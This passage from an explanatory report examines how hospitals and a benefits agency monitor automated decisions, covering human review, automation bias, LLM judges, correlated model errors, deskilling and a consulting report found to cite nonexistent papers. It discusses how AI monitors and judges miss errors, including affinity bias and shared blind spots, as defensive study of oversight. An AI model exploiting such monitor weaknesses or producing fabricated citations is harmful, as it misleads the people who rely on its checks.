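So only about 3% said they did no checking after launch, but this is less reassuring than it sounds. The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT, usually the chief information officer. Almost one in five of these people did not know whether anyone was monitoring the models, so an alarm probably would not have reached them. "Evaluation or monitoring" also covers both a single check after six months and a chart that someone reads every week. Only 51% of hospitals responded. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers for size, ownership and other characteristics, but hospitals with good monitoring may still have been more willing to respond.

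*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that 58.1% of hospitals monitored their systems after launch in 2024. That figure almost certainly counts only hospitals that monitored all or most of their models, so it doesn't conflict with the 79%.

In the survey, 66% of hospitals said a special committee or task force was accountable for evaluating the models, 60% named department leaders, 56% a committee for clinical decision support, 55% a senior executive and 41% IT staff. Three-quarters named more than one. Chang and colleagues compare this to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors form three lines of defence. The comparison holds only if each group has a different job. In Australia, two groups in one department each assumed that the other understood the problem.

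Hospitals now have much more to monitor. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals in the 2025 survey used generative AI, more than double the share a year earlier. The most common use was to write clinical notes from recorded conversations between doctors and patients. These notes have no score or cut-off to chart, so someone has to find errors by comparing the notes with what people said.

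Money and staff have not kept up with health systems' use of AI. In a Healthcare Financial Management Association survey of its members in the second quarter of 2025, 70% of the finance chiefs who answered had some process for governing AI. Only 18% of health systems described their AI programmes as mature, and just half of those had enough resources to put AI tools into use (Fierce Healthcare, *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not*).

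DHInsights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026) describes a July 2026 meeting in Los Angeles where about 50 people, including hospital executives, reached a similar view. They thought hospitals handled approval well but had weak answers about who checks a tool 18 months later. One executive described software that moves urgent X-rays and scans to the top of a radiologist's list. It worked, but it brought permanent training and compliance costs that were not in the business case.

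#### The review of 12 studies

An article that circulated in November 2026, *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026), describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal arrangement for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. The article does not give the review's title, authors or journal, and without the original paper readers cannot check how the reviewers chose the 12 studies or what they counted as formal.

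The article also goes further than this finding allows when it concludes that monitoring after launch was entirely absent. A study may not mention an arrangement that exists, particularly if the researchers finished writing soon after launch. Even if the 12 were a random sample of all projects and had reported everything, finding none in 12 would be compatible with a true share as high as 22%, since

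(1 − 0.22)^12 ≈ 5%.

The claim and the survey's 79% can both be true, because a committee or an IT team may monitor a model without giving the doctors who use it any formal role. Until someone identifies the claim's original source, the national survey is much better evidence.

### Staffing the benefits agency's reviews

The agency needs to review 450 randomly chosen unflagged claims a month to get a usable estimate of the error rate, or about 3,800 to detect a rise from 2% to 3% between one month and the next. Suppose a review takes 15 minutes and a full-time reviewer has 150 hours a month for casework.

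3,800 × 0.25 = 950 hours, or 6.3 reviewers

450 × 0.25 ≈ 113 hours, or 0.75 of a reviewer

The larger audit needs about seven full-time reviewers, and the smaller audit needs less than one. Fifteen minutes is only enough time to read a file. If one claim in ten also needs 90 minutes of phone calls and letters, the smaller audit's 450 reviews take 180 hours and the larger audit's 3,800 take about 1,520 hours, which requires ten full-time reviewers.

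For most agencies, the larger audit would be poor value. With 450 reviews a month and the cumulative-sum chart described earlier, the agency would detect a rise to 3% in three to four months. The larger audit would probably detect it in the first month. During the two or three months of delay, the system would miss 180 to 270 more incorrect claims than usual. To avoid that, the agency would have to pay at least six more reviewers every month, including months when nothing was wrong. Those reviewers could achieve more by investigating suspicious claims.

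The smaller audit is only part of the work. If a second person also reads 90 of the 450 files without seeing the first person's finding, that takes about 23 hours. Recalculating 150 decisions from the written rules, at ten minutes each, takes another 25. With the audit and its enquiries, the total is about 228 hours, or one and a half posts. The agency also needs a statistician, an engineer and a lawyer for a few days a month, and they may be harder to find than the reviewers.

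#### Sampling by risk

If the agency samples the medium and low bands separately, it has to decide how many files to take from each. Suppose that 4% of the 3,000 medium-band claims and 1% of the 6,000 low-band claims are incorrect. To get the most precise estimate, staff divide the sample in proportion to each band's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its results, √(p(1 − p)), where p is the band's error rate.

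Medium band: 3,000 × √(0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 588

Low band: 6,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 597

The two bands should therefore get about 225 files each, although the low band is twice as large. This split reduces the standard error of the estimated number of missed claims only slightly, from about 59 with a simple random sample to about 56. The agency could match the simple sample's precision with about 400 files and save 13 hours of reading.

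Reviewers' time is more valuable when spent on the decisions that would do most harm if wrong. If 60 decisions a month would stop a household's entire payment, a reviewer can spend half an hour on each before it takes effect, which adds up to 30 hours a month. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* recommends a similar division for hospitals, where a later audit may be enough for administrative tasks but decisions about diagnosis and treatment need stronger checks beforehand.

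### Small organisations

The number of reviews needed to detect a given change depends on the error rates, not on the size of the organisation. A small council with 500 unflagged claims a month needs the same 3,800 reviews as a national agency. Even if the council reviewed every claim, it would take almost eight months to do them.

Twenty such councils using the same software could share the work. Each would review 190 claims a month, which takes about 48 hours, for a combined total of 3,800. They would have to run the same version of the software, agree on what counts as an error and have legal permission to combine their results. They could also share a statistician and a lawyer whom none of them could afford alone.

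Pooled figures can hide a local fault. If one council's data feed breaks and its error rate jumps from 2% to 22%, the combined rate rises only to 3%, which looks like a slight deterioration everywhere. Staff should also list results by council. The broken feed would then be obvious, with about 42 incorrect claims among that council's 190 instead of the usual four.

A registry could help councils warn each other about faults. If one council found that a release misread weekly pay, it would record the version, the fault and a test case, and the other 19 could run the test that afternoon. Existing databases of AI incidents are not designed for this. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that each database has its own criteria, and a workshop participant complained that the recorded incidents depend heavily on news coverage. An error in a council's weekly-pay calculation is unlikely to make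 the news, so these databases would probably miss it.

Many small hospitals rely on their software providers instead. In the 2024 survey, 80% of the hospitals that used predictive AI had models from the company that supplied their patient-record system. Such a company could compare results across hundreds of hospitals. Jennifer McCaney, chief innovation officer at UCLA Health, told the Los Angeles meeting that no health system can monitor every AI feature in the products it buys. She expects hospitals to choose partners partly by whether they monitor those features for them. The drawback is that the provider would be checking its own product.

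### Why human checkers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can make people overlook a problem because the machine raised no alert, or follow advice that other evidence contradicts. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested both effects on students in a simulated flying task. When an automated aid failed to announce an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid and watched the gauges themselves. When the aid gave wrong advice that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

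Experts are also susceptible to automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with the help of what they believed was an AI system. The researchers deliberately made its suggestion wrong for 12 of the 40 test cases.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
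|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists resisted it more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still gave the wrong answer more than half the time. An agency that assigns the checking to its newest staff because the work seems simple is giving it to the people least able to do it.

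#### Rare errors

Thirty per cent of the suggestions in that experiment were wrong. In a good system errors are much rarer, which makes them harder to notice. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

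In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found the same effect in a working hospital. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a screening service, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed only 12%.

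Reading a benefit claim differs from searching an image, so these percentages may not apply to the agency's reviewers. But the errors they look for are similarly rare, since 49 out of 50 unflagged claims are correct. If the reviewers also missed 30% of the errors, they would find about six of the nine incorrect claims in a sample of 450. The agency would then estimate that its system misses about 126 incorrect claims a month, when the true number is 180.

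#### Too little time

Even an alert expert needs enough time to check each decision. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, reported that the US health insurer used software to pick out claims for doctors to reject. Over two months, the doctors refused more than 300,000 payments, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. Spending 15 minutes on each claim would have taken 75,000 hours instead of about 100. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors' signatures were no evidence that anyone had checked the software.

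### Whether human oversight gives false assurance

Many laws and policies respond to the risks of automation by requiring a person to oversee the decision. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argued that they can make matters worse. He wrote that the evidence suggests people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the promise of oversight makes it easier for a government to adopt a faulty system and lets officials blame the overseer when something goes wrong. Green would require agencies, before they adopt an algorithm, to justify using it at all and to show that the proposed oversight works.

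The Australian cancellations fit the argument well. An official looked at every case, but the software gave the official no way to exercise the judgment that the law required.

The experiments do not show that human checking is useless, however. Even the least experienced radiologists rejected some of the wrong suggestions. Whether a human check helps overall depends on how many errors people correct and how many they introduce. Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. Reviewers correct 40 of these but wrongly overrule 30 of the 900 good decisions. The final number of errors is

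100 − 40 + 30 = 90.

All that work has removed ten errors. If the reviewers had wrongly overruled 50 good decisions, the result would have been worse than with no review. An agency can measure the effect of review by having its usual reviewers handle old cases whose true outcomes it already knows. Three changes to how reviewers work could improve the result.

In **blind review**, the reviewer judges the claim before seeing the software's score, so they cannot copy it. The software records the reviewer's judgment. This takes longer than approving a finished decision, so the agency may have time for it only in the random audit and for the most harmful decisions. Blind review also doesn't catch errors that occur because the reviewer and the software follow the same mistaken rule.

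**Seeded errors.** Staff place invented claims with known mistakes among the real ones and count how many the reviewers find. Adding 20 to the monthly sample of 450 raises the share of claims with an error from 2% to about 6%, which should also make reviewers more alert. If the reviewers find 14 of the 20, they are catching about 70%, and the agency can use that rate to correct its estimate of real errors. For example, finding 6 real errors would suggest that the sample contains about 9 (6/0.7). One month's result is very rough, because the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. After six months at the same rate, the range narrows to between 61% and 77%.

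Seeded errors test reviewers only on mistakes that somebody thought of. Reviewers may also learn to recognise invented claims, so these should be as untidy as real ones. The agency has to remove every invented claim from its error counts and from any data it uses to retrain the system.

**Protected time.** Managers set aside hours for review that they cannot reassign when other work piles up. At 15 minutes a claim, a reviewer can finish 30 in a day of seven and a half hours. A target of 60 would halve the time for each claim without anyone formally deciding to check less carefully. The log should record how long each review took. If the median falls from 15 minutes to four while reviewers find fewer and fewer errors, the system may have improved, but more likely the reviewers have stopped reading the files. The next month's seeded errors will help show which explanation is right.

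## Automated tools that review automated tools, and the loss of human expertise

Reading all 10,000 of the benefits agency's monthly claims, at 15 minutes each, would take about 17 full-time staff. An automated reviewer, which is software that checks another automated system's decisions, can review every claim on the day it arrives.

Automated review is also cheap. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested several kinds of software on 5,003 judgments each, such as whether a student's chemistry answer contained a required point. The fastest took 29 seconds and cost about six cents. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose language model from Google, took 16 minutes and cost about $20. A benefit claim is longer than a chemistry answer, but automated review would still cost the agency far less than 17 salaries.

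### How automated reviewers work

The simplest kind of automated review is a rule check. A programmer writes a condition that no correct decision should break, such as a legal maximum for a payment, and the software flags every decision that breaks it. Rule checks always give the same answer for the same decision, but they catch only the errors that somebody anticipated.

Another approach is to have a second model do the same task and flag individual cases where the two models disagree. The disagreement methods described earlier do something similar for whole batches.

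A language model can also act as a judge. It receives the case file, the decision and a rubric, which is a list of criteria such as "Does the letter give the reason for the refusal?". It then returns a verdict on each criterion, often with an explanation. It can assess letters and case notes that are too varied for fixed rules.

An automated judge's comments are useless if nothing acts on them. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines an assistant that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. An automated gate that was supposed to stop faulty versions flagged none of 100 test conversations, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects.

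The language model that judged the conversations had commented on many of the faults. In a set of 220 conversations, it produced 125 notes about suspected bugs, 114 of them about the customer's order or its confirmation. But the rubric covered only the customer's intent, the brand's tone and personalisation, so 113 of those 114 were recorded as problems of tone. The gate did not use the rubric anyway and reacted only when the assistant failed to reply or broke a fixed rule.

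This evidence comes from one product, and Zhang, Wang and Lei work for the company that studied it, but the mistake would be easy to repeat elsewhere. The benefits agency could avoid it by planting a few known errors and checking that each one reaches a person.

### The Ensemble Monitoring Model

Radiology tools made up about 76% of the AI-enabled medical devices the FDA had authorised by December 2025. Most of those in use lack robust monitoring, according to Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026). Hospitals usually cannot inspect a commercial model's code or training data, so a monitor can use only the scans and the model's outputs.

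*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Ensemble Monitoring Model, an automated monitor for software that looks for bleeding in the brain.

1. The developers train five neural networks with different designs to detect bleeding, using 18,370 labelled head scans from a public collection.
2. Each new scan goes through the commercial model and, separately, through the five networks. Each gives a yes or a no.
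3. The monitor counts how many of the five agree with the commercial model.
4. The radiologist learns whether to place more, less or the usual confidence in the commercial model's answer. If it reported a bleed, confidence drops when at most two networks agree. If it reported no bleed, confidence drops only when all five disagree.

The team tested the monitor on 2,919 scans from its own hospital, using a commercial model that the FDA had cleared.

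| Commercial model's answer | All five networks agreed | At least one disagreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1,479 | 848 | 2,327 |
| Wrong | 138 | 454 | 592 |

The commercial model was wrong on 8.5% of scans when all five networks agreed with it, compared with 35% when at least one disagreed.

However, all five also agreed with 138 of its 592 errors, or 23%. Judging from the counts, 117 of these were bleeds that all six models missed. If the five networks failed independently, each would have to repeat about 75% of the commercial model's errors to produce the 23% figure, since 0.75^5 ≈ 24%. More probably, the same scans were hard for all of them. These scans showed very faint bleeds, or features that look like blood, such as calcium deposits and tumours. Fang and colleagues warn that complete agreement on a wrong answer could give doctors false confidence.

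The monitor's usefulness also depends on how common bleeding is. In the next table, "gain" is the relative increase in accuracy if radiologists re-examine every low-confidence scan, and "false alarms" is the share of scans they re-examine needlessly.

| Share of scans with a bleed | Gain, model reported a bleed | False alarms | Gain, model reported no bleed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
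| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

At the team's hospital, about 6.5% of emergency scans show a bleed. At that rate, the monitor is good at catching false reports of bleeding, but when it checks the "no bleed" answers, the false alarms outweigh the gain in accuracy. A wrong "no bleed" answer could send a patient home with a bleed. The gains also assume that radiologists always read the re-examined scans correctly, which the mammography experiments described earlier make hard to believe.

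### Correcting the flag rate

A manager may be tempted to treat the share of decisions that the reviewer flags as the system's error rate. It isn't, because the reviewer misses some errors and flags some correct decisions. Its sensitivity is the share of wrong decisions that it flags, and its specificity is the share of correct decisions that it passes. The flag rate is therefore

flag rate = sensitivity × true error rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true error rate),

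and solving for the true error rate gives

true error rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator from 1978. The earlier correction for investigators' mistakes was an example of it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes using it for language models that act as judges. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) works out how uncertain the result is when staff have to estimate the two rates from a labelled sample.

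Suppose the agency's reviewer flags 8% of decisions, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The true error rate is

(0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03/0.75 = 4%.

The sensitivity could then fall to 0.50, for example if claimants started making a kind of mistake that the reviewer's developers never saw. If the flag rate stayed at 8%, the true error rate would be 0.03/0.45, or about 6.7%. For 10,000 decisions, the two situations look like this.

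| | Sensitivity 0.80 | Sensitivity 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions flagged | 800 | 800 |
| Flagged decisions that are wrong | 320 | 333 |
| Wrong decisions that the reviewer passes | 80 | 333 |
| True error rate | 4% | 6.7% |

Staff can detect the slip by examining a random 450 of the 9,200 decisions that the reviewer passed. They should find about four wrong decisions in the first case and 16 in the second, a gap too large to attribute to chance. They could not detect the slip from the flag rate, and investigating every flagged decision would not help much, because 40% of them are wrong in the first case and 42% in the second.

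Those human labels have to be recent, because last year's sample would still give a sensitivity of 0.80. They also have to be reliable, because a person who overlooks the same errors as the software will record them as correct decisions.

The correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). If they are 0.55 and 0.50, the denominator is 0.05, so an error of one percentage point in the flag rate changes the corrected estimate by 20 points. When the flag rate is zero, as with the coffee assistant, the formula gives zero or a negative number whatever the true rate.

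Most uses of the formula also assume that the reviewer is equally accurate on everything it reviews. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, used GPT-5.4 to classify pairs of items from the reviews as similar or not. In a sample of 164 pairs with known answers, the model correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs (a sensitivity of 87%) and 91 of the 94 dissimilar pairs (a specificity of 97%). The study then applied these rates to 65,704 pairs, and lists the assumption that they stay constant as a limitation. Even if they do, the sample had only 70 similar pairs, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 93%. An agency that measured its reviewer on one scoring system and used the same figures for another would be assuming more than the study did.

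### Shared errors

A second check is most valuable when it fails on different cases from the first. Suppose the agency's system is wrong in 5% of cases and the reviewer misses 20% of those errors. Then 1% of all decisions (5% × 20%) are wrong and go unnoticed. If the reviewer learned from the same records as the system and therefore misses 60% of the errors, the figure is 3%. At 10,000 decisions a month, that is 300 unnoticed errors instead of 100.

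Adding more reviewers may not help if they miss the same errors. Two reviewers that each miss 20% of errors, independently of each other, would together miss 4%. But if there are 500 wrong decisions and both reviewers miss the same 60%, the agency pays for two reviews and still passes 300 wrong decisions.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. This agreement was substantially higher for models that were individually accurate, and for those that shared a developer or underlying architecture. An agency that buys the most accurate model both to make decisions and to review them may therefore get a less independent check.

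*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, even after allowing for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Harder questions explained little of the trend. The study also found an "affinity bias", in which a model used as a judge gives higher scores to models that resemble it. If one language model writes the agency's decision letters and a similar one grades them, high grades may partly reflect the resemblance.

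Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether a different design would solve the problem. Using nine sets of material that people had already rated, they compared three language models with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. When the decision model Jev was wrong and most confident, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

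Some of those errors may be disagreements about how to grade. On one set of essays, almost half the human labels were averages that fell halfway between two levels, which the researchers rounded up. Several judges also graded more strictly than people did, which could reflect unwritten conventions among the raters. So 96% probably overstates how often the judges shared a real mistake. There is stronger evidence that adding a second model helps little. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated passing a decision model's least certain verdicts to a language model. Even with thresholds chosen using the correct answers, this beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. Using more expensive language models raised accuracy by even less.

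### The case for automated review

People also miss errors, and they read far fewer files than automated tools do. The screening radiologists described earlier missed 30% of cancers when cancer was rare. Four versions of the WATCH paper contained a false theorem before Prinster and colleagues found the error with an AI model's help. In the brain-scan test, at least one network disagreed with the commercial model on 454 of its 592 errors, and a hospital without the monitor would have had no signal about those scans.

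Automated review can also direct experts to the cases that most need them. If the reviewing tool has a sensitivity of 0.80, the agency's staff could read the 800 flagged decisions and 450 of those that passed, and find about 324 wrong decisions in roughly 313 hours. In the same hours, they could read 1,250 decisions drawn at random and expect to find 50 wrong ones. Even if the tool's sensitivity fell to 0.50, the flagged decisions would contain far more errors than a random sample of the same size.

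This is a strong argument for using automated reviewers, even fairly poor ones, to choose which decisions people examine first. The benefit lasts only while the agency also examines some of the decisions the software passed, using people who can still recognise errors without its help.

### Whether experts lose their skill

Deskilling is the loss of human skill after a machine takes over the practice that maintained it. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a US survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

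#### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). The study covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who use a camera to examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and the date of each examination then determined whether the software was on. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

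| | Examinations | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before, without the software | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, without the software | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with the software | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided detection rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But random assignment determined only which patients had the software after it was introduced. The before-and-after comparison is observational, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall.

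The workload also changed. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that doctors may have found less because the extra work left them tired or hurried. He also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

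The table's last row fits the workload explanation quite well. Detection with the software was also lower than before its introduction. A change in patients or schedules on all days would have that effect, but the difference could also be due to chance. The randomised comparison is between the two "after" rows. The gap there is 2.9 points with a standard error of about 2.3, which is weak evidence that the software helped.

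*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists further objections. The study has no figures for how long doctors spent examining the bowel, and two other measures did not decline significantly. The first measure, the average number of adenomas per examination, is poor evidence against deskilling. It fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the main result, and the drop was not significant because this measure varies more. The second measure is better evidence, because doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, about 0.06 per examination. These growths are more dangerous, but they also tend to be larger and easier to see.

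van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter that shares the study's title, propose a less alarming reading. If software reliably spots growths, doctors may practise spotting less and pay more attention to other parts of the examination. The letter argues that this becomes unsafe only when hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the software is absent or wrong. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori, replying to this and other letters, called their own work hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials.

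#### Newer evidence

A Norwegian trial found no deskilling. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without detection software, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
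|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The trial does not directly contradict the Polish study. Its last phase came after the doctors had stopped using the software, whereas the Polish doctors were switching between aided and unaided days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling might occur during use and fade afterwards. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it. The trial could also have missed a real effect, since the confidence interval for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%.

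A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), analysed 4,712 examinations from one hospital over three years, half of which used detection software. Doctors' detection rate without the software did not decline. But they could have improved through ordinary experience over those three years, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

Experiments with simpler tasks point the other way. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants had AI help with 12 mathematics problems and then lost it. They went on to solve fewer problems and skip more than people who had never had help. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) varied the price of AI help with logic puzzles. People asked for help more often when it was cheap, and those who had asked did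 worse once it was gone. Some may have asked because they were already struggling. The researchers used a statistical model to account for initial ability and found that people who had reasoned more for themselves improved more.

In these experiments, people learned something new over a short period, so the results are more relevant to an agency's trainees than to an investigator with 20 years' experience. Direct evidence about experts is thin. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for studies of doctors' unaided performance after exposure to AI and found only the Polish study. With the Norwegian and Japanese results added, the evidence makes deskilling among experienced staff a reasonable worry but does not establish it.

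Some lost skills may not matter. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who once feared that doctors trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would be unable to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Over the next 15 to 20 years, he says, the technology improved until doctors could handle many complications without opening the abdomen. This argument works when a better machine removes the need for a skill, but it is less persuasive for people who check machines, because they are needed for the cases the machine gets wrong.

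### When the auditors get worse as well

The agency tests its automated reviewer by comparing its judgments with those of human auditors. If the auditors become less skilled, the test results can improve even as the judgments of both the reviewer and the auditors get worse.

In the month when the reviewing software's sensitivity had fallen to 0.50, it flagged 333 of 667 wrong decisions and passed 333 (figures are rounded). Suppose the auditors now spend most of their time on flagged decisions and are out of practice with the rest. They still recognise every error the software flagged, but they miss 80% of the errors it passed. The table scales their findings up to the month's 10,000 decisions.

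| | True figure | What the auditors record |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 667 | 400 |
| Wrong decisions that the reviewer flagged | 333 | 333 |
| Reviewer's sensitivity | 50% | 83% |
| Error rate | 6.7% | 4% |

The recorded figures are almost the same as in the earlier month, when the true sensitivity was 80% and the true error rate was 4%. The flag rate hasn't changed either. Managers would see a stable system and a stable reviewer, with auditors confirming both, even though the number of wrong decisions that pass has risen from 80 to 333.

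If the agency retrains the automated reviewer on labels that miss errors, the software learns to treat those errors as correct decisions. New auditors who learn the job from the same files learn to overlook the same errors.

This chain is an inference. The colonoscopy studies and the puzzle experiments did not follow auditors, and the studies of correlated errors did not involve people whose skills were declining. The 80% figure is also a deliberately bad case. If the auditors overlooked 20% of the errors that passed, they would record a sensitivity of about 56% and see that something was wrong. The agency therefore has good reason to measure the auditors' performance as well as the software's.

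### The Deloitte report

In Australia, a review of an automated system itself needed review. In December 2024 the employment department commissioned the consulting firm Deloitte to examine the Targeted Compliance Framework, having paused the framework's unlawful cancellations that July. City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report* describes the job as an independent assurance review of the framework and its IT system.

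Deloitte's report, dated 4 July 2025, was 237 pages long and cost A$440,000. Paoli (2025) reported that it cited academic papers that do not exist and contained a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment. Chris Rudge, a health and welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, raised the alarm, according to Newsday (2025). A journalist then sent DEWR a list of doubtful references, including works attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford.

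In a revised version in October, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a language model through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. The firm agreed to a partial refund. In a letter of apology to the department, Deloitte (2025) accepted that its staff had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes".

Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect the report's substance or recommendations (Fortune, 2025). That may be true, since false references do not make the findings about the software false. But the department was paying for work that somebody had checked, and the false references leave readers unable to tell which parts were checked.

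A very simple automated reviewer could have caught some of these errors by looking up each reference in a library catalogue and each quotation in the judgment. Neither the firm nor the department checked the references or quotations before publication. An outsider who knew the field found the problem, and he would have been much less likely to find it if the department had not published the report.

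### Remedies

**Unaided practice.** Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of work or simulation with the software switched off, and separate audits of staff with and without it. Separate audits are easy to justify, because combined figures would hide a decline in unaided skill for as long as the software kept working. The evidence for scheduled unaided practice is only indirect. Wu and colleagues' puzzle-solvers improved more when they reasoned for themselves, but the Polish doctors were already doing almost half their examinations without the software, and if their decline was real, that much unaided practice did not prevent it.

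How people use the software may matter as much as how often it is switched off. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested feedback that prompted people to think about how they were using an AI assistant. When these people later worked without the assistant, their scores were close to, but not above, those of people who had never had it.

The agency can combine practice with auditing. If its 50 officials share the monthly sample of 450 files and judge them without seeing any score or flag, each handles nine files, which takes a little over two hours a month. Nobody knows whether that is enough to maintain the skill, but the agency can detect a decline by tracking how many seeded errors each team finds from year to year.

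If software takes over the easy cases, an agency has less reason to hire juniors, and in 15 years it may have no experienced auditors. Experienced auditors may be better at resisting the software's wrong suggestions, as experienced radiologists were in the mammography experiment described earlier.

It is less clear that trainees have to learn without the software. The inexperienced doctors in Norway got no worse after using it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported that doctors who had trained with a detection aid later did better on quality measures, but the study covered only six doctors. The puzzle and mathematics experiments suggest more caution when software supplies whole answers. A trainee shown a mark on a screen still has to decide what it shows, but has much less to work out when given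 a finished decision letter. No study here compares organisations that kept their junior posts with those that cut them, so the case for these posts depends on the argument that people need somewhere to gain expertise.

**Blind human samples** have the most direct support of the four remedies. If people had not read whole conversations, the coffee company would have had no reason to doubt a gate that reported no failures. The correction formula also shows that no calculation can replace labels for decisions the reviewer passed, so the sample should come mainly from those decisions. The coffee study did not test whether hiding the software's verdict improves human judgment, but the evidence on automation bias gives good reason to hide it.

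*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models from the same developer shared more errors. This gives some reason to buy an automated reviewer from a different developer than the system it reviews, but the benefit may be small. The five networks in the brain-scan monitor had different designs and still jointly endorsed 23% of the commercial model's errors. All five were trained on the same public dataset, and Fang and colleagues could not determine whether the commercial model was too. Rao and Callison-Burch's judges differed even more in design and still repeated one another's errors.

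Recalculating a decision from the statute is a more independent check than any of these because it doesn't learn from past decisions, but it works only where the law sets a definite rule. For other decisions, the agency should test an automated reviewer on the system's own known errors before buying it. Suppose one product misses 60% of those errors and another misses 20%. If 5% of the system's decisions are wrong, the first product would let through 30 wrong decisions in every 1,000 and the second would let through 10, even though the first may have the better score on a public benchmark.

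## Legal duties to monitor and report

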